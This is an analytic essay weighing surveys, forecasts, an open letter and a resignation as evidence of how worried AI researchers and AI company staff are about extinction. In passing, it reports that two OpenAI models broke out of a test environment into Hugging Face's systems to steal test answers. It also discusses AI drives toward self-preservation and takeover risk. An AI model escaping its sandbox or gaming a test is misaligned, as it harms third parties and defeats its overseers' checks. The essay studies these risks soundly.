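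The UCL survey also contains good evidence that asking people about one worry doesn't reveal which other worries they have. Besides the open question, respondents got a list of ways AI could harm people's lives and ticked those they agreed with. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% ticked misinformation and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent. When answering the open question, only 8.8% named misinformation and 4.0% named privacy.

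Some gap was inevitable, because ticking a box takes less conviction than naming a biggest worry. Most of the 91% who didn't name misinformation as their biggest worry had still ticked it, so we can't conclude that the 96.6% who didn't name extinction are unconcerned about it. Karanam comes close to doing so when she writes that most respondents "were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios". That may well be true, but their answers show only that they put something else first.

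### Optimism and worry in the same people

Among the UCL respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or were about equal to them, compared with 57% in a 2023 survey of the UK public. Tech Brew breaks the 87% down into 54% who saw more benefits than risks and 33% who thought they were roughly equal. Another 9% saw more risks than benefits. "87% positive" would be a generous summary, since it includes people who thought the risks of their own field were as large as its benefits.

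Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard looked more closely at this mixture in a 2025 paper, measuring perceived risks and benefits separately so that a person could score high on both. O’Donovan and colleagues report that 40.9% of the AI scientists in that study saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists saw high benefits and low risks, and 9.5% were sceptics who saw high risks and low benefits.

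The data appear to come from a survey described in Bao (2022), *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*. In March and April 2022, 2,352 AI researchers at US institutions rated how likely AI was to bring benefits, such as better health and a stronger economy, and risks, such as greater inequality, lost jobs, threats to personal liberties, and some people gaining too much power. Ratings ranged from "not at all likely" to "certain". Latent class analysis, a statistical method, then grouped respondents with similar patterns of answers.

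The boundaries between these groups are somewhat arbitrary. In the 2022 version, Bao also put 41% of the scientists in the group that saw high risks and high benefits, but she classed 21% as sceptics, more than twice the share in the later paper. The size of the large mixed group seems stable, but the sizes of the smaller groups depend on the analysis.

Bao's list of risks did not include extinction or loss of control, so the 40.9% doesn't measure how many people fear an existential catastrophe. It does show that enthusiasm about AI and serious concern about it often go together. We therefore can't treat a researcher's optimism about the benefits as evidence that they think the risks are small.

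Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar impression of American experts. Between August and October 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 people who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences. About 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 47% were more excited than concerned, 15% were more concerned than excited, and 38% felt both equally.

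The conferences ranged from NeurIPS to business events and included two on AI ethics, the kind Margaret Mitchell criticised AI Impacts for leaving out. Pew Research Center had email addresses for 7,933 people, and about 13% of them took part, most after being offered a $25 gift card. Among women, 36% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 63% of men. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

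Pew Research Center did not report extinction among its specific concerns, so its survey doesn't show how many experts fear it. Comparing it with the UCL survey does show again how much the format of a question matters. When Pew's experts rated each concern separately, 70% were highly concerned about inaccurate information and only 25% about job losses. In the UCL team's open question, the two were almost level, at 8.8% and 7.1%. Job loss was apparently a moderate concern for many experts and the main one for a few, which a single ranking of worries would miss.

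### Do researchers see AI as a normal technology?

O'Donovan and colleagues report that few researchers put extinction first, and they draw the broader conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". The phrase comes from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, with people remaining in control, and they reject the view that it is becoming a superintelligence.

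Many of the answers fit this description. The most common worries were about people misusing AI, as they might misuse any powerful tool. More than 5% of respondents complained about hype, and a similar share said that the public doesn't understand AI. One respondent called current AI "a fancy description of various statistical methods".

Other answers fit less well with the view that AI is ordinary. In the same survey, 51% of researchers thought AGI was inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), which first presented the results, listed "a sense of technological inevitability in AI research" among its main findings. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the team never defined AGI or gave a date for it. Someone who expects it in the 2200s can still see today's AI as normal, and someone with a modest definition may think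 it is nearly here without expecting anything extraordinary. Still, agreement that AI is ordinary is odd in a group where about twice as many people think AGI is inevitable as disagree.

The category labels can make everyday worries sound more ordinary than they are. The respondent quoted as the example for the jobs category feared "massive unemployment" and thought that, unlike with earlier technologies, "this time there may be no way out", because AI might replace white-collar work entirely. The table puts this answer under jobs, which the team lists among the near- and medium-term concerns that support its conclusion.

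What people worry about is weak evidence of how powerful they expect AI to become. One researcher who writes "malicious use" may think of AI as a better tool for scammers, while another who writes it may expect superintelligence within ten years and be terrified of the government that gets it first. Both answers would receive the same code. The survey does show that in 2024 most researchers, unprompted, talked more about people and institutions than about machines escaping control. To find out whether they considered AI a normal technology, the team would have needed to ask what they expected AI to be able to do, and when.

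The paper came out in March 2026, but the survey ran in June and July 2024, before AI companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A researcher who dismissed AGI as hype in 2024 may have had reason to reconsider since.

If researchers have become more convinced since 2024 that AGI is coming, the share naming existential risk has probably risen, because those who believed in AGI then were more likely to worry about extinction. But stronger belief alone would not raise the share much. If every respondent had answered like those who already considered AGI inevitable, it would have been about 5%.

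## Forecasters and safety specialists: two surveys from 2026

The AI Impacts answers date from 2023 and the UCL ones from 2024. In 2026, two smaller groups gave risk estimates. A panel of experts paid to make forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Guests at an invitation-only conference on existential risk put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 25%. The conference guests seem more worried, but the two questions differ too much for the numbers to be directly comparable.

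### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect forecasts from the same people about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wanted experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Over the first three rounds, 339 experts took part: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Only 20 of the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also puts the questions to about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

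LEAP's experts can earn $2,000 a year for taking part, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which had five or six questions each. AI Impacts' respondents spent about 16 minutes on a much longer questionnaire, so LEAP's experts probably thought more about each answer. The accuracy prizes matter less for forecasts about 2100, because nobody can score those in time to award a prize.

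By the third wave, about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the team's lists had completed a survey, and only 3.5% of those from industry had. Murphy and colleagues found that people with ties to effective altruism were more likely to take part, making up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. The team defined ties broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff of leading AI companies were 18% of those invited and 8% of those who answered.

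The team corrected for this by giving less weight to the overrepresented groups, and the results barely changed. This suggests that the overrepresentation had little effect on the questions in those early waves, which covered topics such as electricity use and the share of work that AI assists. It could still skew forecasts of catastrophe, which may be much more closely related to a person's ties to effective altruism than forecasts of electricity use are.

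LEAP asked about catastrophe in Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The outcome was an AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. At today's population, that means more than 800 million deaths. Experts gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians:

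| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk from faster progress, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first.

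The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. A researcher can therefore be fairly sure that AI will cause a deadly accident or a very costly cyberattack, and still think a catastrophe on the scale of a world war is very unlikely.

The table has no overall forecast that doesn't assume slow or rapid progress. We can roughly estimate one from an earlier question about which scenario would come true. In mid-2025, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and 28% to say it had been slow. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, but changed the wording after a critic pointed out, in a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025), that the experts had not been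 asked for that probability. If we treat the shares as probabilities anyway, and assume that the risk under moderate progress lies between the other two, the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 is between 4% and 8%.

Even that range may be out of date, because AI has been advancing faster than the panel expected. In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, experts predicted the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR had measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel's overall estimate should move closer to 10% as rapid progress becomes more likely.

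Most of these experts are optimistic about AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in Wave 8, 57.5% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, close to the 56% of AI experts who said so in Pew Research Center's 2024 survey. Among LEAP's members of the public, 42% expected a positive effect, far more than the 17% of the public in Pew's survey, perhaps because LEAP recruited most of them from people who had worked hard on earlier forecasting studies.

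### The Summit on Existential Security

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the Summit on Existential Security for people who lead or shape work on existential risk. Before the 2026 summit, its organisers asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 of them allowed their answers to be published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people put the probability at 70% or more. The lowest answer, 5%, was the same as the median researcher's answer in the AI Impacts survey.

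The question did not mention AI, so the 25% is an estimate of existential risk from all sources. Most attendees probably had AI in mind, but one wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed.

Attendees also disagreed about what would count as disempowerment, so two people who imagined the same future could give very different answers. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, and added that this might not be bad. Another would not call a future disempowerment as long as human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as we know them were gone.

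Attendees who gave high estimates did not always want to spend more on stopping rogue AI. When the organisers asked which risks deserved more of the community's resources, 43 of the 59 chose "more" or "much more" for people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. The average answer for takeover by AI systems with bad goals of their own was slightly in favour of spending less. Some attendees may have meant only that this problem already gets a good share of the money.

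The strongest criticism of the survey came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who wrote that CEA had invited people partly because they already held beliefs common at a few offices where effective altruists and AI safety researchers work. According to the commenter, the organisers then encouraged them to read memos by leading members of the same circle, polled them, and presented the results as the views of leaders in the field. The commenter guessed that this circle accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

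OllieRodriguez, replying for the organisers, accepted that the description of the guests was fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the critic had overstated the effect of the memos. Soon after the reading list opened, the organisers began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and some memos they had promoted did poorly. OllieRodriguez also thought many people had probably filled in the survey before reading much, but did not have full data on this.

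This is a decent answer about the memos, but it hardly addresses the invitations. Other commenters pursued that issue, naming several groups that care about existential risk but don't belong to the circle. These included campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. An attendee replied that about half of the listed groups were decently represented.

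A broader guest list might have lowered the median if it had added more academics, but adding more people from MIRI would have raised it. In an earlier survey of 44 people working on long-term AI topics, respondents from MIRI gave an average probability of 80% that the future would be ruined because AI systems did not do what their developers intended. The average was 28% among those who named another employer. With samples this small, a few invitations can change the result.

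CEA has said little about how it chose the 2026 guests. For the 2023 edition, a committee of eight advisers picked some guests and about 25 other people recommended less well-known contacts, according to CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023*. That summit had around 160 places. If the 2026 event was a similar size, the 59 published answers would cover little more than a third of the people there.

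### How much of the gap comes from the questions

Both questions stop at 2100, but they have little else in common:

| | LEAP, Wave 9 | Summit survey |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Over 10% of people die within five years | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Cause | AI | Anything |
| Condition | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | None |
| Who answered | Experts in AI, economics and policy | Invited specialists in existential risk |
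| Median by 2100 | 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) | 25% |

LEAP's two figures differ by a factor of five, depending on the assumed speed of progress. The 10% figure, which assumes rapid progress, is the better one to compare with the summit's, because summit attendees mostly expected rapid progress. Their median date for AI able to do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, was 2033. LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, even though their definition covered only non-physical work.

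The range of causes also explains part of the gap. When LEAP asked for the probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, the median in the rapid scenario rose from 10% to 15%. After these two adjustments, the remaining gap is between 15% and 25%.

The choice of outcome is harder to adjust for. Killing a tenth of humanity is much easier than killing everyone, so LEAP's question should get higher answers. The 2022 study by Karger and colleagues found such a gap. Its AI experts gave extinction a 3% chance by the end of the century and an AI catastrophe 12%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* Its superforecasters rated a catastrophe more than five times as likely as extinction. If LEAP had asked about extinction alone, its 10% might have been closer to 2% or 3%.

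But the summit question also counted permanent disempowerment, which could happen without anybody dying. At least one attendee thought this was more likely than extinction. LEAP did not ask about it, so we can't tell whether its experts consider it unlikely or would have given an estimate as high as the summit attendees'.

Another 2026 survey suggests how much a looser definition of catastrophe can raise the estimates. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). LEAP's experts gave catastrophe by 2030 a chance of at most 1%. But the MIT survey counted as catastrophic anything that caused over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses,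 or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Its death threshold is about one eight-hundredth of LEAP's, and a cyberattack that caused large enough losses would count even if nobody died.

Some of the gap must still come from who answered, because groups can give very different answers to the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, a difference of more than 150 times. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the difference is not typical. But it shows that two groups answering an identically worded question can differ by much more than LEAP and the summit did.

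Asking both groups both questions would show how much the groups themselves disagree. I would guess that the summit's attendees would still give higher answers to each, but by a factor of two or three rather than ten.

### Whether knowledge leads to worry

Safety specialists know the arguments about existential risk better than almost anyone, and they are also among the people most worried about it. One explanation is that the arguments are good, and other researchers would be just as worried if they studied them. In that case, the summit's 25% is an informed opinion that the rest of the field does not yet share. Another explanation is that people who are already worried go into safety work and learn the arguments there, in which case the figure mostly reflects who chose the career.

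*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey by Severin Field. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 of them (about 10%) replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, then said how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field did not ask them for a probability of catastrophe.

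About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a researcher can think that a risk deserves serious work and that people tend to exaggerate it.

About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This was one of the four safety ideas, and it claims that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Another 21% said they knew the idea well or fairly well. Field's abstract mistakenly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it.

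People who knew the safety ideas were less dismissive of the risks. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23. Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and lack of concern as strong, but a correlation of that size means familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

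A few safety researchers may account for much of this correlation. Their average ratings in Field's results are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field ran the project. They disagreed far more than any other group that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. As specialists, they also knew the field's terms. Adding seven such people to a hundred others could produce a weak correlation even if familiarity made no difference among the rest.

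People can also know an argument without knowing the term for it. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. Many of them can't have known the term, but they may have picked up the idea from a colleague or a film, or worked it out themselves.

Field's survey included an experiment to test whether arguments cause worry. Each respondent read a short passage chosen at random, then rated the nine statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected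 only a large effect, which a few minutes of reading was unlikely to have on people who work with AI for a living.

The audience at the Harvard event had more time with the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports estimates from 89 people before and after an hour with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and one of the paper's two authors. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

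This suggests that hearing the arguments can make newcomers more worried, at least for an evening. But there was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The answers from before the event are more useful. People who knew little about the subject already gave estimates about as high as those who knew a lot, so some of this audience apparently became worried before studying the subject. However, newcomers who weren't worried had little reason to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

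Both explanations are probably true, and they reinforce each other. For example, a student who finds an argument for AI risk troubling might read more, apply for a fellowship, and end up among colleagues who take its conclusion for granted. Another student who finds the same argument silly might go to work on computer vision. Ten years later, the first would know all four safety terms in Field's questionnaire and the second would know none, but their opinions would have differed since they first heard the argument.

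This kind of sorting makes agreement among safety specialists weaker evidence than it looks. If everyone who considered the arguments and settled on 1% then chose another career, their estimates would be missing from the summit, however carefully they had thought about it. Sorting can also lower estimates among ordinary AI researchers. Someone convinced that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to help build it, so those who remain may be less worried partly because some of the most worried have left or never joined.

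## Open letters and resignations by AI company staff

Nobody appears to have published a representative, anonymous poll of staff at the leading AI companies, and other surveys include few of them. LEAP's panel, for example, had only 20 members from the biggest companies. Each company has a full list of its employees and could easily poll them, but if any has asked about extinction, it does not seem to have published the answers.

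Journalists have relied on interviews. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes a CNN story in which a researcher who had recently left an AI company said that "a majority would say there's some chance of it killing everyone". This is one person's impression, and "some chance" could mean 0.1% or 50%. A majority of published researchers might well say the same, since 58% of those in the AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

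The main evidence of worry among AI company staff is what they have done in public, such as signing letters and resigning. People who do these things usually attach their names to their opinions, and sometimes risk money. But they are self-selected, and nobody records what their silent colleagues think.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about the automation of AI research, in which AI systems would take over designing and training their successors. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi reprints the full text. The signatories see a real risk that progress will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argue that society may then need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and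 the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". He thought they wanted the option of one later, with a third party to support it.

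The timing probably helped the letter attract signatures. Shortly before it was published, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan reports widespread alarm about this inside and outside the companies.

The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signatories on the day of publication (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of the 1,134 people on it, 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The other 18 worked at companies such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. The total reached 1,273 two days later (Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, 2026) and nearly 1,400 by September (CNN, republished by KSL as *'Gambling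 with our lives'*).

Many of the signatories were very senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of its co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. But the list also includes people who don't build AI, such as recruiters, salespeople and a content producer.

On the evening of publication, the AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories at three companies with the number of employees each had on LinkedIn. Thezvi gives the results:

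| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

LinkedIn headcounts are rough, because some employees have no profile and others still list an old job. The Google figure is even less reliable, because its 199 signatories came from across Google, including the cloud business, while the 10,219 employees seem to be only those of Google DeepMind. The true share for Google DeepMind would then be below 1.9%. If the mix of employers stayed the same as the list grew, about 5% of staff at the three companies had signed by September.

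The share of researchers who signed was probably higher than the share of all employees who did. Thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and notes that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed.

### Why signatures don't measure fear of extinction

The share of staff who fear extinction could be higher or lower than about 4%, because people can sign without that fear or have it without signing.

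The 70 signatories who left public comments gave very different reasons for signing. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace of AI development was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that slowing AI development could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed risks to safety, jobs, democratic institutions and the environment. All three could have signed while considering extinction very unlikely.

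Other commenters were clearly thinking of catastrophe. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that makes "catastrophic or existential risks from AI much more likely". David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Clyde described his own fear, but most of the others gave an opinion about risk or policy, so we can't tell how they felt.

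The letter's vagueness was probably deliberate. Thezvi argues that leaving out the full scale of the danger let people sign without endorsing any particular view of it. Nate Soares of MIRI was glad the letter existed but called it "softpedaling". He objected to the phrase "that outcome is not guaranteed" because, by his account, some experts put the chance of the technology destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others at more than 90%.

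Worried employees might also have had many reasons not to sign. Some may have shared Soares's view and wanted a stronger letter. Others may have distrusted the government, feared trouble at work or not heard about the letter in time. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of published researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If Anthropic's staff had the same opinions, about 2,100 of them would give that answer, nearly four times as many as signed on the first day.

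The differences between companies are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's high share may mean that its staff are more worried, which would fit its founding by people who left OpenAI over safety. But its chief executive had signed and the company endorsed the letter, so signing carried little risk, and some employees may have felt they ought to. Signing was more awkward at Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A signature from Meta may therefore be stronger evidence of conviction than one from Anthropic.

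Some critics doubted that the signatories were sincere. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote: "It is their company. They could just stop." This objection has some merit when applied to a chief executive, though one company stopping would not stop the others. It has much less merit when applied to an engineer, who can stop only their own work. Other critics suspected that large companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. That suspicion could apply to any employee with shares, but at least one signatory had the same worry. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he firmly opposed letting companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

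Two earlier letters mentioned extinction explicitly. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement, quoted in full by TIME, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn", an open letter that listed human extinction among the possible dangers and asked AI companies not to punish staff who raise concerns in public. All the current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously. Two years later, scores of OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name, which suggests that speaking up had become safer, though staff may also have become more worried.

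### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, was one of the Anthropic employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". He resigned six weeks later. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In a thread on X on 8 September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The thread had more than 170 million views within ten days.

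His most quoted claim was that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. It is about other people's beliefs and includes no probability. People who think there is a 1% chance of extinction by 2030 and people who think it is almost certain could both agree that AI "could" kill us all by then.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He believed that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

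Coxon was more definite about his own view in later interviews. He told the BBC that without a slowdown soon there was "a strong chance" of AI ending humanity in the near term, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). His fear was about future systems, and in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* he says that AI is safe for people to use today. Answering questions online, he wrote that going slower could reduce the risk to zero, but only with "radical action".

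Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls Coxon a whistleblower, but he did not accuse Anthropic of any particular wrongdoing. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected it would eventually have to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his to keep. He said this showed that he had nothing to gain from making Anthropic look valuable. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but the slowdown he wants would probably make them worth less, so he seems unlikely to profit from it.

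### Are AI company staff frightened?

Coxon told the BBC on 13 September that people at AI companies were "genuinely frightened". *Forlod sit job i protest* (Hougaard, 2026), a Danish report on the interview, adds that several of Coxon's former colleagues worried every day about the consequences of their work, and that others had considered buying land. The News International describes colleagues quietly making backup plans, including buying rural property.

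Other outlets made the claim broader as they repeated it. According to the introduction to Hougaard's article, Coxon said that every employee of AI companies is very worried. But in the interview as Hougaard reports it, Coxon spoke of people at these companies in general and some former colleagues in particular. He gave no number, and a researcher who had worked at two companies could know only a small fraction of their staff well.

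The contingency plans are weaker evidence of existential-risk worry than they first appear. According to both reports, the colleagues who considered buying land feared instability, which might mean unrest, cyberattacks or an economic collapse. A house in the country could help with any of those, but it would be little use against an AI able to kill everyone. Coxon himself has said prepping won't help in an AI takeover. Considering a purchase also costs nothing. The number of people who bought land would be stronger evidence, but nobody has reported it.

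Some current staff have backed up Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied to the thread that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this within the next decade at more than 10%. The CNN report on KSL's website says he put it under 10%, but Stanciuc quotes the post as ">10%". Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. In a follow-up, he pointed to a company report that says current AI poses little risk of this kind.

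Hubinger's estimate is more than double the AI Impacts survey's median of 5%, even though the survey question set no deadline and also covered severe disempowerment. But Hubinger is a safety specialist who used to work at MIRI, and his estimate would not have stood out at the Summit on Existential Security, so it is weak evidence of what engineers at his company think.

Drake Thomas, who also works on safety at Anthropic, gave the clearest statement of fear. According to Slashdot, he wrote that he would give up all his shares in the company "for a 1% higher chance we make it out of this situation alive", and that he expected many colleagues across the industry would too. He promised readers that staff were "actually just f**king scared" and not engaged in clever marketing. One employee of a leading AI company told CNN that the fear of AI harming humanity kept them awake at night. That is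 closer to evidence of strain, but we can't tell from one account how many people have lost sleep, taken sick leave or burned out.

Other insiders sounded less certain. In September 2026, a few hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that "for the first time" he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast, and that he was not sure. Daily dread can't have been universal if a senior researcher was only starting to ask this then. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more worried about the pace. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, but he did not mention being afraid.

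Coxon has said that the two companies differ. In Open's *‘AI could kill us all’*, he argues that many people at OpenAI have not fully taken in the risk. This is hard to reconcile with his claim about what "the people building AI" believe, unless he mainly meant people at Anthropic or more senior people at both companies.

Few employees have said publicly that they are not worried. One OpenAI employee who signed the pacing letter, posting as viemccoy, came closest, writing that there were "a thousand beautiful futures waiting for us" and opposing a halt to AI development. We should not expect many such statements, because an engineer who dismisses the subject has little reason to say so, and news outlets have little reason to report that an employee is not worried. Dozens of people in the industry publicly supported Coxon, according to CNN. The three largest employers of the letter's signatories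 have more than 26,000 employees, most of whom have made no recorded statement on the subject.

### What the critics say

Most of Coxon's critics argue that fear among AI company staff is a poor guide to the danger, which is a separate question from how common the fear is. They don't deny that staff are afraid.

Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air conditioning technician about climate change. Whether AI could kill everyone depends on biology, weapons, infrastructure and how governments respond, and someone can be excellent at training models while knowing little about any of these. Coxon was also fairly junior. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes him as "a low-level Anthropic employee for all of four months".

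The comparison to an air conditioning technician is less fair on the speed of progress. VandeHei and Allen point out that staff at the big AI companies use new models weeks before the public does and see early training data on future models months in advance. They may therefore have good reason to expect powerful systems soon, even if they are no better than anyone else at predicting how those systems will affect society. Staff are also well placed to know whether their colleagues are worried, so Coxon's account of his colleagues deserves more weight than his forecast. Delangue later offered to help with the safety measures that Dario Amodei had proposed, so he evidently thinks there is something to worry about.

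The News International reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Coxon's warnings outright at a Goldman Sachs conference and had previously called claims of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense". Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models and would lose a lot of money in a slowdown. This doesn't make Huang wrong, but it is a reason to look for his argument instead of taking his word for it.

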